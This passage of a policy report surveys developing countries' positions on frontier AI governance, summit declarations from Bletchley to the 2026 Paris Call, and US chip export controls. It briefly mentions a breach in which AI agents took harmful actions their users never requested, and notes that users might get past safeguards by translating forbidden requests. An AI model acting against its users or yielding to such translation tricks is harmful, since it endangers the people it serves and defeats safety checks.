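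A year earlier, in September 2025, the Indian diplomat Sibi George explained India's objections more fully. He told the Security Council that "stigmatisation of technologies should be avoided" and that access for developmental uses "must not be restricted" (George 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*). He also accepted that AI carries risks, called for governance and standards to address them, and supported collective efforts to regulate military AI. India was therefore asking for regulation that does not restrict civilian access.

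India could accept independent testing of its own models without giving up the right Jaishankar described. A Bengaluru company that has to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release still builds and owns the model. A conflict would arise if a foreign or international body could forbid the training run, or if the company had to give the model's parameters to an evaluator India did not trust. The Call proposes neither. Its proposed institution would "enable verification" and convene states at a threshold, but the Call does not specify what the states would do once they met.

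Barbados and the DRC put participation first. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued on 24 September that a technology affecting every state needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Her formula would not give each state a veto, so a majority could adopt a testing standard that some states opposed, provided every state had a real chance to influence it. Barbados was also due to host the second in-person meeting of the UN's scientific panel in November, a modest but practical way for a country of under 300,000 people to participate.

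The DRC's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, told the Assembly that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide" and backed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a proposed fund for capacity-building. In the Council, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, also of the DRC, objected to developing countries becoming "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", as Dunya News quotes her. Her complaint is about industry as much as rules, because the DRC would still be a user of foreign models even if its officials sat on every standards committee in Geneva. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, similarly spoke of a digital divide turning into an AI divide and asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. He states no position on frontier controls in the passage that Jahangir and Hendrix quote.

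Some of these governments used minerals as a bargaining argument. Suminwa linked AI infrastructure to cobalt, of which her country is the world's largest producer. Lamola tied South Africa's claim to a role in rule-making to Africa's minerals, and asked for more of them to be processed on the continent. The argument has some force because AI hardware depends on mined materials, but the leverage this gives exporters is over supply and prices. Threatening to withhold cobalt seems unlikely to improve a test for biological-weapons knowledge. Argentina's president also mentioned critical minerals that week, but as a reason for companies to invest, and did not link them to who should write the rules.

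### Nigeria and Argentina

Vice President Kashim Shettima delivered President Bola Tinubu's address to the UN General Assembly on 24 September. Its best-known line is "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Jahangir and Hendrix describe Nigeria's position as pushback against a risk-first approach. The full text, in allAfrica's *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), is less definite. Tinubu compares AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, and attributes much of the anxiety about AI to distrust among nations. He describes Nigeria's spending on broadband, research and digital infrastructure and invites the world to work with its young people. He does not name a safety rule or claim that anyone is using safety to keep Nigerian firms out.

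The knife comparison fits misuse, where the harm depends on who holds the tool. It fits the Hugging Face breach poorly, because the AI agents took harmful actions that their users had not asked for. Even for misuse, the comparison supports some controls, since many countries restrict who may buy dangerous tools. A test comparing how much a model helps attackers and defenders would answer the question Tinubu raises.

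Later in the address, Tinubu lists cyberattacks, terrorism and organised crime among the threats that "exploit the gaps between our national responses". He did not connect that passage to AI. If he had, it would have been an argument for international cooperation on models that can find and exploit software flaws. Vanguard's *UNGA 81* (2026) reports that Kashifu Inuwa, who runs Nigeria's information technology agency, called for a more inclusive global approach in New York the same week and said that new technologies must expand human capabilities instead of deepening inequality. Nigeria is warning about tone and asking for inclusion, and its position is compatible with a testing rule that its officials help to write.

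Argentine president Javier Milei told the UN General Assembly on 23 September that putting governments in charge of AI innovation meant giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised not to regulate pre-emptively, and offered tax incentives and limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents. Idiart (2026), in *Javier Milei, ante la ONU*, also reports that he rejected state control of AI.

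Milei also used the speech to promote Argentina as a base for AI. CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026) quotes him as saying that Argentina has the critical minerals, energy and talent to compete at every link of the AI value chain, and that it wants to be the most competitive place in the world to develop the technology. Argentines were debating a bill to allow companies run by AI, and Perfil's *Milei cuestionó los controles a la IA* (2026) connects his speech to that bill and to the "Súper RIGI", a scheme of incentives for large investments.

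Limited liability deserves more attention than the tax breaks because it caps what a company's owners can lose. If an AI agent causes damage greater than the company's assets, the victims bear the rest. Some victims could be abroad, since an agent operating from Buenos Aires can break into a hospital's computers in Montevideo. Neighbouring governments therefore have an interest in Argentina's choice, even though Milei presented it as a matter of Argentine freedom.

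### Similar words, different objections

Milei, Tinubu and Dar all warned against limits on AI, but their positions differ. The difference would show if the UN General Assembly, after talks open to every state, voted to require independent testing of all models above a high compute threshold.

A rule adopted by a vote of 193 governments would give Dar most of what he asked for, because no small group would have made the decision. Mottley would also have less reason to object. Milei's argument would still apply, since he opposes giving governments this power at all, and the vote would only involve more officials. Tinubu's response would presumably depend on the reasons for the rule. He objects to policy driven by fear, and a threshold based on documented incidents would be harder to dismiss as paranoia than one based on speculation. India would look at what happened after a failed test, and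 whether Indian developers kept control of their models.

If the United States and China agreed on the same threshold in private and enforced it through their control of chips and cloud services, Dar, Mottley and Wagner would all have grounds for protest, however well the rule protected them from attack. Milei could object too, but his reason would still be that governments were limiting private invention, which would apply even if Argentina had taken part in the negotiations.

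None of these speakers explicitly alleged protectionism. China's charge of "digital hegemony" comes closest among the remarks at the Council, but it concerns dominance, which a country could seek without any interest in protecting a particular firm.

### What had changed since September 2025

The Security Council had held an open debate on AI almost exactly a year before, on 24 September 2025, under South Korea's presidency. States without a Council seat could ask to speak, and India did. The debate covered AI in international peace and security generally, with much of the attention on weapons. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* summarises speakers as calling AI a "double-edged sword" whose misuse, especially by the military, could pose an existential threat. Secretary-General António Guterres pressed for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026.

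Frontier safety is a recent addition to Pakistan's longer campaign for arms control. In 2025, Pakistan focused mostly on military AI. Its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said that AI without human control could destabilise the global order, and that the UN Charter and international law must fully govern its military uses (Arab News, *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI*, 2025). Dar kept that theme in 2026 and added pacing and gatekeeping, which had since become live issues. By November 2026, Pakistan's envoy had returned to military AI at the UN Security Council, insisting on human control over nuclear decisions and describing current wars as proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting (Geo News, *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race*, 2026).

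Nigeria's emphasis also shifted, from making requests of other governments in 2025 to mostly telling them to calm down in 2026. In its 2025 speech, Nigeria said that "AI must stand for 'Africa Included'" and asked for debt relief, a fair share of mineral wealth and a narrower digital divide, according to a summary by the United Nations (2025). The line about paranoia came a year later, after warnings about AI from scientists and company heads had become much louder. The two speeches are consistent, because a country that fears exclusion has reason to worry when discussion turns to AI's dangers.

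India, too, shifted its emphasis, from asking in 2025 that nobody restrict access to asserting in 2026 a right to build. The US position barely changed. According to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, which approves of his stance, Kratsios had already told the Council in 2025 that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. Developing countries calling for a UN role therefore knew that the government of the country with the most leading developers would resist.

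### Industry, alliances and exposure to risk

Governments with comparable levels of development disagree widely about controls. Their AI industries explain some of what India and Argentina said, but very little of the variation elsewhere. India's plans for national models explain why it talks about a right to build, and why a promise of testing help might not impress it. The hope of an industry can have a similar effect, as in Argentina, where Milei was competing for investment that other countries might regulate more heavily. But the UAE funds its own models and still signed the Call, as did Canada and Germany. Among countries with little chance of producing a frontier developer soon, Kenya signed, Liberia asked the Council to act, and Nigeria complained of paranoia.

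Alignment with Washington or Beijing also explains some governments' positions better than others. Rodríguez Yebra (2026), in *El discurso completo de Javier Milei, en la ONU*, read Milei's whole speech as an attempt to be the best soldier in Trump's battles, and its line on AI certainly suited the White House. But Milei had campaigned against the state well before Trump returned to office, so he would probably have said much the same without the alliance. Dar praised China's new AI organisation, which Pakistan helped to found, and his demand for UN forums overlaps with Fu Cong's.

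The signatories are harder to explain by their alignment with the United States or China. Bahrain and the UAE are close security partners of the United States, and the UAE needs American licences for its chips, yet both signed an appeal for international oversight that the United States did not join. South Africa signed although China, its partner in the BRICS group of emerging economies, did not.

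Exposure to risk is the most natural explanation and the most difficult to test, because none of the speakers estimated the damage an AI-assisted attack could do. It explains which examples governments choose more clearly than whether they will accept controls. Pakistan faces a nuclear-armed rival, and Dar worried about miscalculation and having less time to make decisions. The rivalry surfaced in 2025, when George told the Council that a neighbouring country had sponsored terrorism "under the nuclear overhang for decades". But India is just as exposed to a nuclear crisis with Pakistan, and it did not ask for frontier AI development to slow down.

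Kenya and Nigeria make the best comparison. Neither trains frontier models, both have young populations and many start-ups, and both rely on digital payments, which a capable hacking tool would threaten, for much of their daily commerce. Neither is firmly aligned with the United States or China. All three explanations predict similar positions, yet Ruto endorsed mandatory testing three days before Shettima read out the line about paranoia. Personal conviction or Nordic diplomacy may explain the difference. The two governments may also agree more than their statements suggest. Nigeria did not oppose pre-release testing in its address, and Tinubu can also sign the Call that Ruto signed.

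## How have summit declarations weighed safety against access?

Governments have also taken joint positions on frontier AI in a series of non-binding summit declarations that began in Britain in 2023. Each declaration records wording that many governments were willing to sign. Between November 2023 and February 2026, the number of endorsing countries rose from 28 to 89, while references to the dangers of the most capable models disappeared from the text. The Paris Call of November 2026 included those dangers again, and had nine signatory states a day after its launch.

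| Declaration | Frontier risk and testing | Access and open models | Sovereignty | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Warning of catastrophic harm; support for safety testing | Capacity-building for developing countries | National approaches may differ | 28 |
| Paris, February 2025 | A nod to earlier voluntary commitments | Access as a priority; open models, within national rules | Countries own their "transition strategies" | 57 |
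| Rio (BRICS), July 2025 | Risk in general terms | Access and capacity-building | National regulation and state sovereignty | BRICS members |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Neither, apart from shared tools and benchmarks | Affordable AI resources; open-source applications "where appropriate" | Respect for national sovereignty | 89 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks; common evaluations | Public store of testing methods; benefits of open weights | Standards set or recognised by national authorities | 9 |

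### Bletchley and Seoul

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or accidental. Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda endorsed the warning. Their declaration also supported AI capacity-building in developing countries, though much more briefly. Pouget (2024), in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, credits the meeting with helping set the tone of the global conversation, with strong American support.

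The Seoul summit of May 2024 added promises from companies. Sixteen developers agreed to define the level of risk they would treat as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Two of the sixteen were from the United Arab Emirates and one was from China, but none was from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Ministers from 27 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Chile, endorsed a statement on safety, innovation and inclusion, but China did not.

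### Paris, February 2025

The emphasis shifted toward access at the next summit, which France hosted with India as co-chair. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces the statement, whose first listed priority is "promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides". The signatories also wanted to avoid market concentration and help developing countries build AI capacity. They planned to focus their practical work on open AI models, in line with each country's own rules.

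In a short passage on safety, governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised further work on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity", chiefly disinformation. They did not mention testing before release or any dangerous capability.

Nine countries took a concrete step on access at the summit by founding a platform for "public interest AI" to support shared data, computing, audits and technical assistance. Five of them (Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria) are developing countries.

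Fifty-seven states signed. The published list numbers 58, but Estonia appears twice. Seventeen of the signatories belong to the Global South:

- Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa;
- Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay;
- China, India, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and the UAE.

The African Union Commission also signed. Participants came from more than 100 countries, so many of the governments represented in Paris evidently did not sign.

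Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit agreement, for nearly opposite reasons. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, the British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit against over-regulation. Playing down frontier risk therefore contributed to Britain's refusal and did not win over the United States, the other main sponsor of the Bletchley process.

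### Rio, July 2025

Five months later, the leaders of the BRICS countries adopted a separate statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. No rich Western government helped write it. Brazil, as chair, counted eleven members: itself, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, whose membership was still unclear.

The leaders put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. They asked for broad access and capacity-building for developing countries, and for governance that respects national regulation and sovereignty. They also wanted protection against excessive data collection and mechanisms for fair payment when developers use other people's material. They agreed that governance should mitigate potential risks, but did not commit to testing frontier models before release.

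The Rio priorities closely resemble those of the G77, as expected given the overlap in membership. BRICS works by consensus, so Ethiopia or South Africa could in principle have blocked a sentence it disliked. Neither has that influence over a text drafted in London or Paris. China could have blocked a testing requirement in the same way.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the first summit of the series to take place in the Global South. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, reproduces the declaration, which has seven pillars. Each comes with a voluntary product:

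- **Democratising AI resources:** the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI.
- **Economic growth and social good:** a "commons" of successful AI uses that other countries can copy.
- **Secure and trusted AI:** a shared collection of technical resources, tools, benchmarks and good practice.
- **Science:** a network of research institutions.
- **Access for social empowerment:** a platform for exchanging experience.
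- **Human capital:** principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development.
- **Resilience, innovation and efficiency:** principles for efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure.

The Charter is the part of the declaration that comes closest to answering the G77's demands. Its stated purposes are to promote access to foundational AI resources, support innovation that suits local needs and strengthen resilient AI ecosystems, while respecting national laws. But governments only "take note" of it, which in diplomatic usage acknowledges a document without adopting it. The declaration attaches no fund, quantity of computing power or deadline to the Charter, and a government could cite it when requesting chips but would not be entitled to any under it.

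The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. Under the security pillar, governments recognised the importance of secure systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks that enable innovation. They also said it remains important to better understand "potential security aspects". This language is milder than the Bletchley warning, which several of the same governments had signed.

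The New Delhi text dropped human rights and the UN as well as safety. The Paris statement had referred to human rights and to the UN's planned Panel and Dialogue, and India had put the UN at the centre in Rio only seven months before New Delhi.

Frontier developers made two more voluntary commitments at the summit. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both Indian and global companies made them. The first is to publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second is to strengthen evaluations in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, companies and governments would develop data sets,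 benchmarks and expertise together, and each participant would keep "flexibility" over its tools and methods.

Opinions of these commitments differed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told Nolan that "any commitments at all is a good sign" and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control with greater urgency than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome. Brakel is right about the content, because a company could fulfil both commitments without checking whether its model can help to make a weapon.

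Published figures for the declaration's support vary, mostly because sources count different things at different times. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Together these make up the 88 endorsers announced on 21 February, which some headlines reported as 88 countries. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, bringing the final total to 91 endorsers, 89 of them countries. The figure of 81 in the headline of The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) looks like a mistake, since the article itself gives 88. The article's partial list of endorsers includes the United States, China, Britain and Russia, as well as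 developing countries such as Brazil, Ethiopia and Bhutan.

Frontier safety had its own track at the summit. At the closing session, ministers, heads of international bodies and safety experts discussed how developing economies could act collectively to shape safety and standards "rather than remain rule-takers", according to NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*. The phrase comes from the summary by NeGD, the Indian government's division for digital services, and is not attributed to any minister. At least the organisers saw safety as something developing countries should help design, a more ambitious position than the declaration's.

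### Geneva and Shanghai, July 2026

The UN's Global Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The ranking covers governments as a whole, so it cannot show how poor countries differed from rich ones. But it suggests that the silence on frontier risk in New Delhi reflected many governments' top priorities.

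The Dialogue produced a summary by its co-chairs instead of a negotiated declaration, so no government has signed it. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw convergence emerging:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access;
- divides in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI;
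- human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention throughout an AI system's life;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to meet.

Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the four main debates in Geneva, but testing frontier models is not among the areas of convergence. The second point of convergence goes further than the New Delhi declaration because it connects the shortage of computing and skills to the ability to govern AI as well as to use it.

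Ten days after the Dialogue, China opened its annual AI conference in Shanghai, where 29 founders signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation a year earlier, and its provisional headquarters is in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion among sceptical policy specialists, who noted that the organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more about appearances than clear commitments. Some thought China had done more for capacity-building through its open-source models than through diplomacy. Although the speakers are anonymous and an American think tank hosted the discussion, the organisation's membership does weaken a claim to speak for the Global South.

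The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026) contains more on frontier safety than the New Delhi declaration. China, as chair, warned that advances in frontier AI threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It called on leading companies to proceed prudently, build in guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. It also asked for open-source development "in a responsible manner" and equal rules for all countries.

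Mutual recognition of standards is the statement's most useful idea for a small developer. If Kenya and Brazil accepted each other's certificates, a company could pay for one round of testing and sell in both countries. This would work only if each government trusted the other's tests, an issue the statement does not address.

The statement is weak evidence of what developing countries think. The embassy's page is dated 17 July, the opening day of a conference that ran until the 20th, so China had evidently written what "the Conference recognised" before most of the discussion took place.

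### The Paris Call, November 2026

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a partly virtual meeting that led to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Early reports counted six signatory states, matching the list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026): Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The text remains open to new endorsements, according to the Canadian page. By the next day, the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. None of the nine is in Latin America or South Asia, and Sierra Leone is the only African state and the only poor country.

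The Call's language is stronger than anything in the New Delhi declaration. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. Developers commit to disclosing capabilities and known risks and to building ways to shut down models they control, even during training. Governments and companies also commit to sharing information about serious incidents. The companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

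The commitments leave developers some discretion, since they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak, and that it sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Ten days later, the two leading AI powers were still far apart in public, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows.

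The Call's signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and benchmarks. They want evaluation methods and results to be accessible "to countries across different regions". A regulator in a developing country such as Sierra Leone could use such a repository without joining anything, but the Call contains no fund, training programme or computing time to help it run the tests.

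Developers acknowledged the danger that people may remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and said it was important to address this while keeping the benefits of openness for research, innovation and safety. They did not say when a model is too dangerous to publish, a question the South Centre and the G77 also avoided.

Two other provisions matter to countries with no frontier industry. Policymakers recognised that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Companies promise to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A government that cannot write its own standard could recognise Britain's, which would be cheap and quick but would leave it following another country's rules.

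Sierra Leone signed anyway. Its president, Julius Maada Bio, wants both stronger international cooperation on frontier AI security and a greater African voice in global governance, according to his office's *Sierra Leone’s President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*. He evidently did not see the demand for a greater voice as a reason to withhold support for cooperation on security.

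### Did hosts buy support by dropping obligations?

The signature counts suggest that declarations draw wider support when they don't address frontier AI risk in detail. Eighty-nine countries endorsed a text that doesn't mention risk, while nine signed one that covers it in detail. A second declaration presented in Paris that week, on protecting children from AI, fits the same pattern. Dozens of countries backed it, including the UAE, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). The UAE had signed the September call for testing frontier models but was not on the Dutch list for the Paris Call.

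But the totals are not comparable. Britain invited only a small group to Bletchley, so the 28 countries there reflect its guest list. India ran a large public summit and kept accepting signatures afterwards. The Paris Call had been open for a day when the Dutch government published its list, and only about 50 people, many of them company heads and researchers, had joined the discussion. Some absent governments may never have received an invitation.

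The summit declarations also had few obligations to drop. The Bletchley Declaration placed no enforceable duty on any state, and the firmest promises in Seoul came from companies. Between 2023 and 2026, the declarations dropped a subject, and with it the political pressure that comes from leaders naming it.

There is also little evidence that developing countries demanded the removal of the wording about catastrophic harm. Nine of them accepted it at Bletchley, in a text that gave much less space to their own needs. The omissions in New Delhi fit American preferences better. The United States had refused to endorse the 2025 Paris statement, which referred to the UN and human rights, but it endorsed the New Delhi text, which mentioned neither. Nolan reports that at the New Delhi summit the White House's Michael Kratsios rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged countries to build on American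 technology. India also had its own reasons to avoid a quarrel with the United States, since it was seeking investment and joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, during the summit. The negotiations were private, so American influence on the omissions is an inference from the texts and their timing.

Britain refused to sign the 2025 statement partly because it did not address national security, but then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not address it either. This shows that a government's support for a declaration depends only loosely on what the text contains, as governments sometimes sign to please a host.

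### Access and local testing as safety measures

Indian officials could argue that New Delhi did not trade safety for access, because safety depends on where and how people use a system. If a model refuses to give dangerous medical advice in English but gives it in Bengali, it is unsafe for a patient in Dhaka, even if it performed well in a San Francisco laboratory. Testing in under-represented languages could find that fault. It could also show whether users can get around a safeguard by translating a forbidden request, which matters to people everywhere.

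Access can also protect people. A bank in Lagos cannot repair flaws that attackers have found with a frontier model if its staff are allowed to use only weaker tools. On this view, the commitment to multilingual testing and the shared collection of benchmarks are safety measures that the Bletchley governments had neglected.

Much of this is right, and it weakens the charge that the New Delhi summit ignored safety, but it does not justify leaving out frontier risk. The companies promised to test whether their systems work well across languages and cultures, and a model that works well in Hausa may also explain in Hausa how to attack a power grid. Access helps defenders only if someone checks how much it helps attackers. One document can also cover both aims. The Paris Call could have included funding for testing institutes in Africa, and the New Delhi declaration could have kept a sentence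 on frontier risk from the Bletchley Declaration, which India had already signed.

### Invitations and drafting

Developing countries have had little part in initiating these texts. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN's advisory body on AI (reproduced by Digital Watch), examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and concluded that international discussions had left out "whole parts of the world". Okolo and Raji describe a "glaring absence" of leadership by these countries in the major meetings, which Britain, South Korea and France led before India did. They object to inviting governments to the sidelines or asking them to sign agreements that others have already drafted.

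Invitations have since broadened. France brought India, Kenya, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea into discussions at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues, though only the G7's own leaders issued the declarations. Several specialists whom Tanner and colleagues quote saw the Geneva Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. The UN has so far provided for only one more session of the Dialogue.

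Countries that help draft an agreement do not always sign it. Okolo and Raji record that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI and human rights. None of them had signed it by July 2025. Cost, domestic politics or the usual slow pace of treaty-making could explain the delay.

At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which aims for ethical and inclusive development and a leading role for Africa in AI governance. Unlike the New Delhi declaration, it specified an amount of funding. It proposed a $60 billion fund for infrastructure and early-stage companies, though African governments would still have to find the money.

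## Are chip export controls seen as safety or as denial?

Any fund for African AI infrastructure would have to spend much of its money on chips, and American companies design most of the best AI chips. The United States can therefore decide who buys them, even when a factory in Taiwan makes them. It has used that power since October 2022, mainly against China, and in November 2026 it extended licensing requirements to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. US officials justify the controls on national security grounds. China calls them coercion, while Malaysia, India and the Gulf states have mostly negotiated for better terms.

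### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. It rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800 because it performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values. A data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more falls in the strictest category. BIS also measures performance per square millimetre, which stops manufacturers from escaping the rule by dividing a powerful design into smaller chips.

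Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the buyer's parent company. When reviewing applications, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case. In guidance issued on 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters to seek licences to supply any company whose ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary is therefore treated as Chinese.

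A licence can also carry conditions. In January 2026 BIS became more willing to approve sales of two powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, to China. According to the law firm Covington (2026), an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, though this is a test of the hardware and does not evaluate AI models. The rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

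For years, a Chinese company could avoid the controls by renting remote access to chips in Malaysia, because no chip was shipped to China. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from arms-embargoed countries. That equals about 760 H100s, which would take around five months at full speed to perform 10^25 FLOP, the threshold proposed at Seoul. The limit applies to linked data centres as a whole and to operators that take on such customers after buying the chips, but smaller rentals remain possible.

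### What the controls are for

National security and AI safety are overlapping but different aims. National-security controls limit who holds a capability, while safety rules address whether a model, whoever built it, could do serious harm and whether its safeguards work.

| Rule | Main change | Official aim |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the top AI chips going to China | Slow China's military modernisation |
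| October 2024 | Advance approval for vetted data centres abroad | Quick and reliable exports to secure sites |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing, with country caps | Manage the global spread of advanced AI |
| January 2026 | Easier approval for some sales to China | Allow vetted sales under security conditions |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access; licences for five more countries | Stop foreign actors from using US computing power to threaten US security |

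The January 2025 rule came closest to AI safety. It controlled the parameters of the most powerful closed models and set security obligations for approved data centres, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). These measures protected models from theft but did not test what the models could do. The November 2026 rule is further from safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems from the remote-access control on the grounds that they do not pose the same national-security threat. But an American company could train a dangerous model on exempt chips in Malaysia without breaking the rule.

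Some supporters also want to preserve an American advantage. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS also mentioned promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. In July 2025, President Trump had already ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program for this purpose. Under the programme, groups of companies offer foreign buyers packages of American chips, models and software, with government support.

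The terms of the January 2026 policy also make the security argument harder to accept. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, reports that the policy implemented Trump's plan to allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Paying the US Treasury does not make a chip less useful to a foreign army. A defender of the policy could reply that Nvidia already had a newer generation of chips, so selling the H200 gave away less than it would have a year earlier.

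### The diffusion rule and its caps

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, days before leaving office. It would have divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Britain, could buy chips almost freely. Arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. India, Brazil, Kenya, Malaysia and the Gulf states were in the large middle group, as were Poland and Switzerland.

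According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS would presume approval of licences for a middle-group country until the country had used up its allocation, and would then deny further licences. Every country in the group had the same basic allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. That was one chip for every 28,000 people in India and one for every 700 in Malaysia.

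Malaysia would probably have reached its cap of 50,000 H100s, which would cost $1.5 billion at an assumed price of $30,000 each. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Much of that pays for land, buildings and power, but chips are a large part of the cost of an AI data centre. The same cap would have been far above what Kenya was likely to buy.

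The cap was also less strict than it looked. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, did not count towards it. Approved American cloud companies could build outside the allocation if they kept most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries. An American company might therefore have kept installing chips in Malaysia after local companies had used up the quota. The cap would have affected who owned the computing power more than whether Malaysia hosted any.

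BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before most of its requirements were due to take effect. Gupta and Reddie (2026) note in *The LLM Mirage* that the Commerce Department cited the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations but did not address the weapons risks the rule was meant to reduce. They see this as an example of how security policy drifts into bargaining over industry when nobody has defined the harm it should prevent.

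The announcement also warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, risked breaching US export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report. A company in a developing country that could not get Nvidia chips would therefore take a legal risk by buying the main Chinese alternative.

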